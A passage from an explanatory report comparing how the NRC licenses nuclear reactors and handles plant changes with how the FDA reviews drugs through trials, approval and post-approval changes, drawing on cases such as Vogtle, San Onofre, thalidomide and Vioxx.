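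The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) shows that each unit received permission to operate about a week after the company gave notice that all the ITAAC were complete. Shoreham had waited about five years. Part 52 therefore achieved one of its main aims, avoiding finished plants sitting idle while regulators and opponents argued.

It didn't make construction quick. The owners planned to finish the units in 2016 and 2017, but they entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. The NRC concluded in its report that its work did not unnecessarily delay construction. *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, lists an 11-month delay in approving the design and an 8-month delay in issuing the license. These accounts are partly compatible, because Nichol's two delays came before the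 license was issued and the NRC was judging what happened afterward.

Changes to the approved design caused a lot of work. The slides for the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* count nine exemptions and 195 requests to amend the two units' licenses. Lochbaum explains that a combined license produces so many requests because the company has to get approval before changing anything the NRC has already reviewed and accepted. Under two-step licensing, a company could reroute a pipe without asking because the NRC had not yet approved the plant for operation. Opponents can challenge an amendment to a combined license, and the company pays for the agency's time.

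Some of these changes were foreseeable. David Matthews, who had directed new reactor licensing at the NRC, said in Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* that designers and customers were already collecting changes before the agency approved the design. They could put off any change that would not alter the safety findings until they had the license, so a large backlog built up. A regulator that insists on a complete design early may therefore receive one that the applicant already intends to revise.

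Some of the ITAAC used undefined terms, set needlessly strict limits or failed to explain in enough detail how to do a test. Even with criteria agreed in advance, the company and the NRC still had to use judgment during construction to work out what they meant, which they did through weekly public meetings and trial runs.

Meeting every ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria) did not prove that Vogtle Unit 3 was ready for service. The Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* describes a pipe brace that needed fixing during startup, after the NRC had found every criterion met. The fix required license amendment number 189. Startup tests were still necessary because they examined how the whole plant behaved, while each ITAAC covered only a particular feature.

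The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina also got combined licenses in 2012 for two reactors of the same design. They canceled the reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. An early license protects investors from a late refusal by the regulator, but not from rising costs or a contractor's bankruptcy.

### Why developers have gone back to two steps

The companies behind the newest American reactor projects have chosen to get a construction permit first and an operating license later. This suits a first-of-a-kind reactor, whose designers expect to learn during construction, because the company can start with a preliminary design and change many details without amending a license each time. But the NRC may refuse to let the company operate the reactor it has built.

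TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024 and received it on March 9, 2026. Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* that the lead contractor withdrew in September, but that TerraPower said work would continue and kept its 2031 start date for service. In early December the company was still preparing its application for an operating license.

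The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) received a permit in September 2026 to build a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. It has had an early site permit there since 2019 (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). TVA has therefore combined the two systems by settling most questions about the site years in advance and leaving the final safety decision until after construction.

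A third permit went to X-energy's gas-cooled reactor at the Long Mott site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026) reported on November 2 that the NRC had finished its safety review of the design, and the agency issued the permit soon afterward. None of the three projects has a finished plant that a refusal would waste, so they can't yet show whether going back to two-step licensing was wise.

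In March 2026 the NRC also completed Part 53, an optional set of rules for reactors of any type. Much of the older framework assumes a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 relies more on analyzing each design's risks, so a company with a different technology should need fewer exemptions. A company can still choose between two-step licensing and a combined license. Part 53 therefore affects what an applicant has to prove more than it affects when the NRC can refuse.

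TerraPower expects to be the first company to apply under Part 53, according to the NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026). The agency is still writing guidance for Part 53 applications. TerraPower will thus seek its operating license under different rules from those that governed its construction permit. It chose this, whereas LILCO had new emergency planning requirements forced on it. But both cases involve the risk, common to all late decisions, that the standard may change while the company is building.

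### Faster reviews and earlier construction

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for NRC decisions on building and operating new reactors, and the agency now aims to decide on construction permits within that time. The NRC took 14 months to decide at Clinch River and nearly four years at Vogtle, but the two aren't directly comparable because at Vogtle it also had to settle most of the case for operation.

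If the NRC misses the time limit in Executive Order 14300, the application is not approved by default and the applicant still has to wait. The order instead puts financial pressure on the agency by calling for caps on the hourly fees it can collect, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies do more before they have any permit. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two main changes:

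- The legal definition of "construction" would cover only parts whose installation could affect an important safety function. A company could put permanent materials in the excavation or build ordinary generating equipment without waiting for a permit, provided that the work had no safety significance.
- Once the NRC had accepted an application for review, a general license would let the company start building certain important components too. A general license applies to anyone who meets its conditions, without a separate decision on each project.

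The proposal would also allow less technical detail in an application for a construction permit, as long as the NRC could still make the required findings. By the first decision, an applicant might have spent more money and the reviewers might know less about the design. Both changes would make it harder to refuse a project at the stage when refusal should waste the least money. The NRC expects the rule to shorten construction schedules without reducing safety. Early work on a turbine building is unlikely to endanger anyone, but it could still create the momentum toward approval that worried Douglas.

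The proposal would make it easier for plants with combined licenses to change some certified design information without an exemption. The NRC cites Vogtle, where some change requests may have had little to do with safety.

Early site permits would no longer expire, but the NRC's conclusions about information that can go out of date, such as population and earthquake risk, would remain settled for only 20 years unless the company updated them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

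### Dividing the questions between early and late reviews

Refusing a reactor or a long AI training run early wastes less money, but a later decision can draw on better evidence. The reactor cases suggest sorting questions by when good evidence becomes available. A regulator can examine a site, its evacuation routes and the company's ability to manage the work before construction, and it gains little by waiting. It cannot know whether the welds are sound until they are made, or how the whole plant behaves until it is built.

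Late reviewers also need protection from the pressure to approve, and a rule against considering money already spent is not enough. Giving the late decision to different people, such as the independent licensing board at Byron, may work better.

Someone also has to absorb the loss when a finished project is refused. New York could get LILCO to give up a finished reactor because it could let the company charge higher rates. A safety regulator usually has nothing to offer, so it needs the legal power and political support to make the owner take the loss.

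## How a drug is approved, step by step, and what each step catches

Drug companies routinely absorb the kind of loss that made Shoreham so hard to refuse. More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Companies abandon most of these drugs after a disappointing trial, before the FDA has to decide on approval. Most of these failures come in fairly small trials, before the company has paid for the largest ones.

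### Two disasters created the stages

Before 1938, an American company needed no permission to sell a new medicine. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its safety. The mixture, sold as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

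In 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application normally took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Each time she declared the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it, which restarted the 60-day review period. She was still asking for more evidence in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

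Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but American patients still received it because the 1938 law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with very little supervision. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 addressed both weaknesses. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed explicit FDA approval before marketing it, according to *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review of six decades of drug failures. The law also gave the FDA authority over human testing, and the agency introduced the IND in 1963. This new early review let testing go ahead unless the FDA objected, which is how the late review, before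 marketing, had worked until 1962.

### Laboratory and animal studies

A company first tests a compound on cells and animals to learn how the body handles it, which organs it damages and at what dose. Toxicologists look for the highest dose that causes no observed harm, then choose a much lower one for the first human volunteers. The company needs no FDA permission for these studies, though it must state whether they followed the agency's rules on good laboratory practice.

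eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* lists what an IND must contain, including the animal data, a plan for each trial, details of how the company makes the drug and any earlier experience with it in people. As with a reactor's construction permit, the regulator accepts an unfinished product. The plan for a first trial can be an outline, provided it is detailed on matters critical to safety, such as monitoring the volunteers' blood. The FDA doesn't expect final manufacturing specifications until the end of testing.

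### The 30-day review and clinical holds

FDA specialists in chemistry, toxicology and medicine then have 30 days to find a reason to stop the trial. Even if the FDA doesn't object in time, the trial can't start without approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people in a study.

For a first trial, the main grounds for a clinical hold are:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
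- investigators who lack the right training
- a misleading or incomplete briefing document for those investigators
- too little information to judge the risks

The FDA can also object to a later trial if it is clearly too badly designed to meet its goals. It can't object to a first trial on those grounds, since its job at that stage is to protect the volunteers rather than to judge how much the company will learn.

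The FDA normally tries to settle a problem by discussion before it orders a hold. If that fails, or if patients face immediate and serious danger, a division director can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days, but if the reply is late, the sponsor still can't start the trial without permission.

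FDA researchers examined all 1,410 first-time INDs that the agency's drug center received in the 2013 fiscal year. Reviewers put 125 of them (8.9 percent) on hold within the first 30 days. They cited clinical problems in 67 cases, product quality in 60 and animal toxicology in 39, sometimes citing more than one. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the plans lacked safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving the drug, or the consent forms described the risks poorly. The drugs in those 62 cases had not shown signs of harming people. Sponsors got 64 of the 125 holds lifted within a year, after a median of 111 days.

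These reviewers mostly caught poor preparation, and rarely a drug too dangerous to test. The hold rate probably understates the value of the review, because sponsors know what reviewers look for and prepare accordingly. But the figures don't show how many of the blocked trials would have hurt someone.

The FDA can also stop a trial that is already running. CancerNetwork reported that four patients had serious reactions, and one of them died, in a Phase 2 trial of lorigerlimab, an antibody for gynecologic cancers. The developer, MacroGenics, paused enrollment and told the FDA. The agency then imposed a partial hold, which barred new enrollment but let patients already in the trial keep taking the drug. As with the drawing error at Diablo Canyon, the regulator learned of the problem from the company. The rules require drug sponsors to report, within seven days, any unexpected death or life-threatening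 reaction that the drug may have caused.

Holds have become more common. FDA records released under the Freedom of Information Act show 747 in 2022, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Companies also started more trials, which explains part of the increase. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66 percent and trial applications by 43 percent.

### The first human dose

British regulators had authorized the March 2006 London trial of the antibody TGN1412 after a review of this kind. The German company TeGenero had designed it to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease by activating immune cells. Staff at Northwick Park Hospital gave it to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Within about 90 minutes, the six began to suffer a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory proteins. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of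 his fingers.

TeGenero had done its animal safety tests on monkeys. Researchers later found that the human immune cells behind the reaction carry the molecule that TGN1412 attaches to. The equivalent cells in those monkeys do not, so testing more monkeys or using higher doses would not have exposed the danger.

Staff had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the antibody before the first fell ill. Waiting a few hours after the first injection would probably have limited the injuries to one man. An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended this kind of spacing for the riskiest new drugs. It also advised basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect, as well as on the largest amount that seemed safe in animals. When earlier tests cannot reveal a harm, limiting how many people are exposed at once can matter more than deciding whether to allow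 the trial.

### Three phases and the question each answers

After the first trial, a sponsor doesn't need the FDA's approval to start each new phase. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can start another trial as soon as it has sent the plan to the agency and an institutional review board has approved it, without a second 30-day wait. The FDA can impose a hold later, but otherwise the sponsor decides whether a drug has done well enough to move on.

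The table gives the purpose and usual size of each phase under the FDA's rules. It also shows how many of 1,000 drugs would remain after each step at the 2014 to 2023 success rates in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from Citeline, a company that tracks drug development.

| Step | People tested | Main question | Share that succeeds | Drugs left from 1,000 |
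|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 | What does the drug do in the body, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work in patients, and what are the common short-term risks? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 55% | 72 |
| Marketing application | No new trial | Does the evidence justify selling the drug? | 92% | 67 |

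868 of the 1,000 drugs fail in the first two phases, and only five or six fail after the company has applied to sell them. Phase 2 is the hardest to pass, and it's often the first proper test of whether a drug helps patients.

The 1,000 drugs are an illustration. Each percentage comes from whichever projects left that phase during the decade, so nobody followed a single group from start to finish. The *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report* from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, gave rates of 52, 29, 58 and 91 percent, which would leave 79 drugs. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put overall success at nearly 14 percent, or about 138 drugs. They used older data, from 2000 to 2015, and assumed that a drug recorded in a late phase had passed the earlier ones even if the database had no record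 of it, which raises the early success rates.

A trial can also fail without having caught a bad drug. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classifies 28,561 trials that stopped early, using the reasons their sponsors gave. Of these, 37 percent stopped because too few participants had enrolled. Only 7.6 percent stopped because of negative results, such as doubts that the drug worked, and 3.4 percent because of safety or side effects. As expected, safety problems accounted for a larger share of stopped trials in Phase 1, and negative results for a larger share in Phases 2 and 3.

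Results for drugs discovered with AI also suggest that the phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites an analysis in which these drugs passed Phase 1 about 80 to 90 percent of the time but Phase 2 only about 40 percent of the time, which is close to the historical norm. The paper attributes the gap to AI having become good at designing well-behaved molecules but not at choosing which biological process to target. The sample was small, at around 60 molecules.

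The high failure rate has also led to a dispute about animal testing. Filipova and colleagues found that about 91 percent of drugs entering human trials in the 2010s failed, roughly the same share as in the 1960s. They attribute 77 percent of failures to biological causes, such as poor safety or weak effects, that animal studies are meant to predict. Several of the researchers work for organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal tests. Groenen replied that decisions during clinical development and the economics of the industry could explain much of the failure rate. *Six decades of evidence* answered that Groenen's evidence did not establish this.

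These figures show that passing animal tests is weak evidence that a drug will succeed in people. They cover only drugs that were tested in people, so they can't show how many dangerous compounds the animal tests stopped.

### The meeting before the expensive trials

Phase 3 usually costs far more than earlier phases. FDA rules therefore encourage an end-of-Phase-2 meeting, where the company and the agency discuss whether it is safe to continue and what the next trials must show. The company should send its plans at least a month beforehand.

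Under the rules, the meeting is optional and scheduling it should not delay Phase 3. But it gives companies some of the protection that builders get from agreed criteria under a combined license. If a company follows the agreed plan, the FDA presumes that the trials' design and objectives are good enough for marketing approval, unless an important scientific development requires otherwise. Because weighing benefits against risks can't be reduced to a list of 398 checks, the agency still has to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, as well as judging the trial results.

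### The marketing application

To sell the drug, a company files a new drug application, or a biologics license application for products such as vaccines and antibodies. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and it seldom refuses one at this point. Citeline's *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare* describes an agency analysis of 103 such refusals between 2008 and 2017, which found that a refusal could add a year and a half to a drug's path to approval.

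Under agreements that Congress renews every five years, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to reviewing at least 90 percent of applications on time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal is ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. These periods start after the 60-day check, so a company can expect to wait about twelve months in all for a standard review and eight for a priority review.

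Reviewers reanalyze the company's data instead of relying on its summary. They also check whether the trials happened as described. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, count 2,836 such routine inspections for the agency's drug center between 2017 and 2023. Other inspectors visit the factories. The FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, but the committee, like the one for reactors, has no veto. In 2020 such a committee strongly opposed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but the agency approved it the next year.

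The FDA approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year. It approved 46 in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. If the agency can't approve an application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and may recommend fixes. The company can then resubmit, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application.

### Why the FDA refuses drugs

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 drugs with new active ingredients whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved half of them, 151, at the first attempt. Another 71 won approval later, after a median delay of 435 days, bringing the total to 222, or 73.5 percent.

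This figure is well below the 92 percent in the table. Sacks and colleagues studied an earlier period, left out biologics and new uses of existing drugs, and counted a drug as unsuccessful if it still lacked approval in June 2013.

Of the 151 drugs that failed at first in the older sample, 89 had problems with the evidence that they worked and 80 had problems with safety, with some in both groups. Only 23 satisfied reviewers on both and failed because of manufacturing or labeling. Many of the weaknesses came from decisions made before Phase 3:

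- For 24 drugs, the company had not established the right dose.
- For 20, the trials measured something that did not reflect a clear benefit to patients.
- For 11, the people in the trials were unlike those who would probably take the drug.

A good end-of-Phase-2 meeting might have caught some of these. The study can't show whether the companies skipped the meeting, ignored the advice or got poor advice.

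Safety problems were about equally common among the drugs that the FDA later approved and those it never approved, but doubts about whether the drug worked affected 76 percent of the drugs that never won approval and 39 percent of those that eventually did. Trials of 11 drugs recorded more deaths among patients taking the new drug than among those taking the alternative, and none of the 11 had won approval by the end of the study.

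The final review therefore catches drugs that don't work well enough, which rarely come back, and drugs that may be good but whose makers have not proved it. The second group is like Byron, whose owner had not yet proved that its contractors' work was sound.

### What the published refusal letters add

Until recently, outsiders had little access to the letters for drugs that the FDA had not approved, so companies could describe a refusal as they liked. When the FDA announced its first release of letters in July 2025, it cited a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, who found that companies' announcements had left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency had asked for a new trial, about 40 percent of the announcements didn't mention it. The FDA says this secrecy led other companies to repeat the same mistakes. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse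 did not reach Three Mile Island.

The first batch contained more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that most were already public, because the FDA includes such letters in the files it releases after approving a drug. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) found that 150 of 202 letters raised quality or manufacturing problems.

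That share is a poor guide to refusals in general, because every drug in the batch later won approval. A company can repair a factory, but it usually can't rescue a drug that doesn't work. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* instead covers 47 failed applications, which the European Union's drug regulator refused or companies withdrew during its review between 2021 and 2025. The most consistent problem was weak clinical evidence, especially poorly designed studies that failed to show a benefit.

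In September 2025 the FDA released 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, called this a significant policy change. The agency blacked out most of the manufacturing details but left most of the clinical criticism readable. It also promised to publish new letters promptly.

Companies objected that publishing the letters could expose trade secrets, and BioWorld reported in April 2026 on a petition asking for clearer rules. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that analyzes the letters, the FDA paused prompt publication that month and resumed it on July 10 with 14 more letters. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes outside experts who support publication but want the agency to do it better.

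### What slips past approval

Even a large Phase 3 trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Reviewers might reasonably dismiss one case as a coincidence.

When a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, the harm can be just as hard to catch. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, people taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right. Vioxx stayed on sale, with a stronger warning from 2002.

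A trial lasting up to three years compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

Those rates help explain why the original trials did not settle the matter. If a company gives a drug to 1,000 people for six months, it should expect about four such events if the drug adds no risk and seven or eight if it doubles the risk. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. *Managing risks in drug discovery* names Vioxx among the cases that made regulators more cautious. In 2008, for example, the FDA issued guidance calling for long heart-safety trials of new diabetes drugs.

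In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA had approved from 2001 through 2010 to see how often unexpected risks emerged after approval. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 percent) had new safety problems. They counted 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label) and 59 public safety notices. The first event typically came about four years after approval.

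A third is a high share, but most of these drugs stayed on sale because doctors could manage the new risk. The count also depends on monitoring, since a regulator that looked harder would find more events.

The study found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline had later safety events at about twice the rate of other drugs. Deadline pressure may have made reviewers careless, or difficult cases may have taken all the available time. Drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than others, so a fast review is not necessarily a bad one. The rate was also about double for drugs that got accelerated approval, which the FDA grants based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later.

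Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order certain safety studies after approval, rather than rely only on voluntary commitments, which companies often failed to finish. Many changes to an approved drug, such as a new factory or a revised label, also need some form of FDA review. The agency can withdraw approval, but doing so is much slower than imposing a clinical hold. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. As at Midland, the company could continue during the dispute.

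### Evidence standards in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently changed what it expects at the start and end of this process. In April 2025 it announced a plan to reduce animal testing, beginning with antibodies, and in December it issued draft guidance that would drop many long studies in monkeys. A 2022 law had already allowed companies to use alternatives such as human cells and computer models. The TGN1412 case partly supports the change, because the antibody had appeared safe in monkeys. But TeGenero's tests on human cells had also failed to detect the danger. Scientists reproduced the reaction only after the accident, when they changed how they presented the antibody to the cells.

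In May 2025, the FDA announced a framework that made the standard for covid vaccines stricter for some people. Makers can win approval for people who are over 65 or at high risk by showing that a vaccine produces antibodies. For healthy younger people, the FDA wants trials showing that the vaccine prevents illness. Commissioner Marty Makary listed the framework among the agency's achievements in an article in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), along with a national priority voucher program that is meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months.

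The broadest change is to the number of trials a company needs. Since 1962 the FDA has usually expected two convincing trials, though it has often accepted one, especially for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then led the biologics center, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one good trial plus supporting evidence would become the default. They argued that a well-designed trial, combined with modern knowledge of how a drug works, can be more informative than simply repeating the trial.

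Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two independent trials. Supporting evidence can partly make up for the lack of a second trial, but how far depends on its quality, which reviewers have to judge case by case. A second trial also exposes more people to the drug before it goes on sale, which gives another chance to notice side effects.

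For some very rare genetic diseases, even one ordinary trial is impossible, because a treatment may suit only a handful of patients. The FDA described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for these diseases in November 2025 and issued draft guidance in February 2026. A company could seek approval after treating several patients successfully, if it could show that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease. The pathway relies heavily on studies after approval, in which the company would have to keep collecting data on whether the benefit lasts and whether new harms appear.

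## How both regimes handle changes after approval

After approval, utilities replace worn reactor equipment and rewrite procedures for decades, and drug makers move to new factories and learn of new side effects. Both agencies handle these changes through change control rules, under which the company first classifies each change. Repeating the original review each time would overload agency staff with paperwork and discourage companies from making repairs.

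### Changes to a running reactor

The NRC's main rule on changes after approval is section 50.59 of its regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows the owner of a licensed plant to change the plant or its procedures without permission unless the change would alter the technical specifications or meet one of eight criteria.

The technical specifications are operating limits and testing requirements written into the license. For example, if they set the interval for testing a safety pump at three months, a utility needs a license amendment to test it every six months instead. A few subjects have more specific rules for changes, and those rules apply instead.

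If the specifications stay the same, the utility's engineers screen the change. They check whether it affects a design function (a job the safety analysis relies on some part of the plant to do), the way people or equipment perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. If it affects none of these, they can make the change. A new digital display that only records the temperature of an office building would pass this screen.

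If the answer is yes, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. The utility must get an amendment first if the change would:

- make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
- make a failure of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of an equipment failure more than minimally worse
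- make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover
- make possible an equipment failure with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
- replace a calculation method that the safety analysis depends on

The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Until then, the test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Read literally, that test covered any increase in risk, however small. The current rule also allows small changes to a calculation method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Comments on the industry's guidance for the rule suggested the example of an engineer who moves a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation and gets answers that differ by less than 1 percent, which is within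 the method's margin of error.

When a change meets none of the criteria, the utility can make it without NRC approval. It must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months, so the agency may not learn of a change until long after the utility has made it. Inspectors can review and challenge the evaluations, but they look at only a sample.

### One digital upgrade, two outcomes

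Replacing an old electrical control with a computer illustrates how the criteria work, because it can give a machine new ways to fail without changing the machine's job. A hypothetical plant has two large pumps, each with its own analog speed control, that supply water to the steam generators. The plant's safety report already covers what happens if both pumps stop or both run too fast.

Suppose the utility gives each pump its own digital controller. The change affects how the plant controls a design function, so the engineers write an evaluation. Both controllers run the same program, so one programming error could stop both pumps at once. But the report already covers the loss of both pumps, and the result would be no worse than the one described there. The engineers also need evidence, perhaps from testing and the controller's record at other plants, that such an error is too unlikely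 to noticeably raise the frequency of that accident. If they have it, and the upgrade doesn't affect the barriers or the calculation methods, the utility can install the controllers without asking the NRC.

Now suppose the utility saves money by having one computer run both the pumps and the valves that send steam around the turbine. A single error could cut off the water and open the valves at once. If the report treats these as separate events, the combination may be a new type of accident. The utility would need an amendment unless it could show that the combined failure was much less likely than the accidents in the report. The second design could need approval even if its computer were better and its software better tested than the first design's, because it connects systems that the original reviewers assumed were separate.

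The protection system that automatically shuts down a reactor has several independent channels so that one failure can't disable them all, but identical software in every channel could defeat that protection. Duke Energy sought a license amendment in 2008 to install a digital protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC approved it about two years later. For less important equipment, NRC guidance since 2018 has let utilities use engineering judgment to show that a shared software failure is sufficiently unlikely.

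### License amendments

An application for an amendment reopens only the part of the license that the change affects, but the standard is no lower than for an initial license. Both the NRC's older rules and its newer rules for advanced reactors, in eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, require the Commission to apply the considerations that govern an initial license.

Members of the public can ask for a hearing on a license amendment. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the NRC must hold a requested hearing before the amendment takes effect. The case concerned the release of radioactive gas from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Congress changed the law in 1983, so the NRC can now issue an amendment first and hold the hearing afterward if the change involves no significant hazards. Roughly, this means the change would not significantly raise the risk of a known accident, make a new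 kind of accident possible or significantly reduce a safety margin.

A reactor owner can make some changes with no evaluation and others with an evaluation that the NRC may read later. Still others need NRC approval, and opponents can delay the most hazardous of these by asking for a hearing.

### San Onofre and the problem of self-classification

The utility itself decides whether a change needs permission. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in Units 2 and 3 at San Onofre, one of the largest replacements possible at a nuclear plant. Each generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor and heat the clean water around them. Edison sought license amendments for some related technical specifications, but it concluded under section 50.59 that the new generators themselves didn't need one.

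In January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 started leaking after less than a year of operation. Inspections found early wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two units. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had used a computer model that badly underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, and in Unit 3 the tubes had vibrated against one another. The leak was small, but Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

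The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to question Edison's evaluation. In a full amendment review, reviewers might have missed the modeling error too, since they often rely on a manufacturer's calculations. But NRC specialists would at least have seen the design before installation, when changing it would have cost far less.

The case is relevant to the NRC's July 2026 proposal. According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal would let utilities use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal, and would let them switch some analysis methods without approval if they have an acceptable program for validating those methods.

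### Changes to an approved drug

The FDA sorts changes by degree of risk instead of using a list of yes-or-no questions. In 1985 it created three ways to report a manufacturing change. It later explained that it did this because some changes could significantly affect a drug's safety or effectiveness and others were less likely to. The current rule, section 314.70 of its regulations (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*), classifies a change by whether it has a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

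| Class | When the maker can sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | After the FDA approves a supplement to the original application | Using a new chemical process that may leave different impurities |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives a supplement, unless it objects | For a protein drug, using equipment of a different design that doesn't alter the process |
| Moderate, in a category the FDA has cleared for faster action | As soon as the FDA receives a supplement | Adding a stronger safety warning to the label |
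| Minor | At once, with an account in the next annual report | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

The four rows cover most of the possible forms of review. A major change needs affirmative approval. A 30-day notice is a default-permit review, like an IND. Within the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change is really a major one or that information is missing, and either reply keeps the changed drug off the market. The agency has no advance veto over a change that takes effect immediately, but if it later disapproves a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

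A drug company initially chooses the class of each change, as a utility does. A company that calls a major change minor might sell the altered drug for months before the FDA reads about it. However, the company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it sells the altered drug, including changes that it only has to mention in an annual report. The FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which implemented a 1997 law, added this requirement.

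**Changes that make a drug safer.** Many of the changes that a company can make without waiting for FDA approval increase safety. It can add a test to its quality controls, strengthen a warning or delete an unsupported claim. It generally needs approval before removing a warning. If strengthening a warning also required prior approval, doctors would be without the new warning while the FDA considered it.

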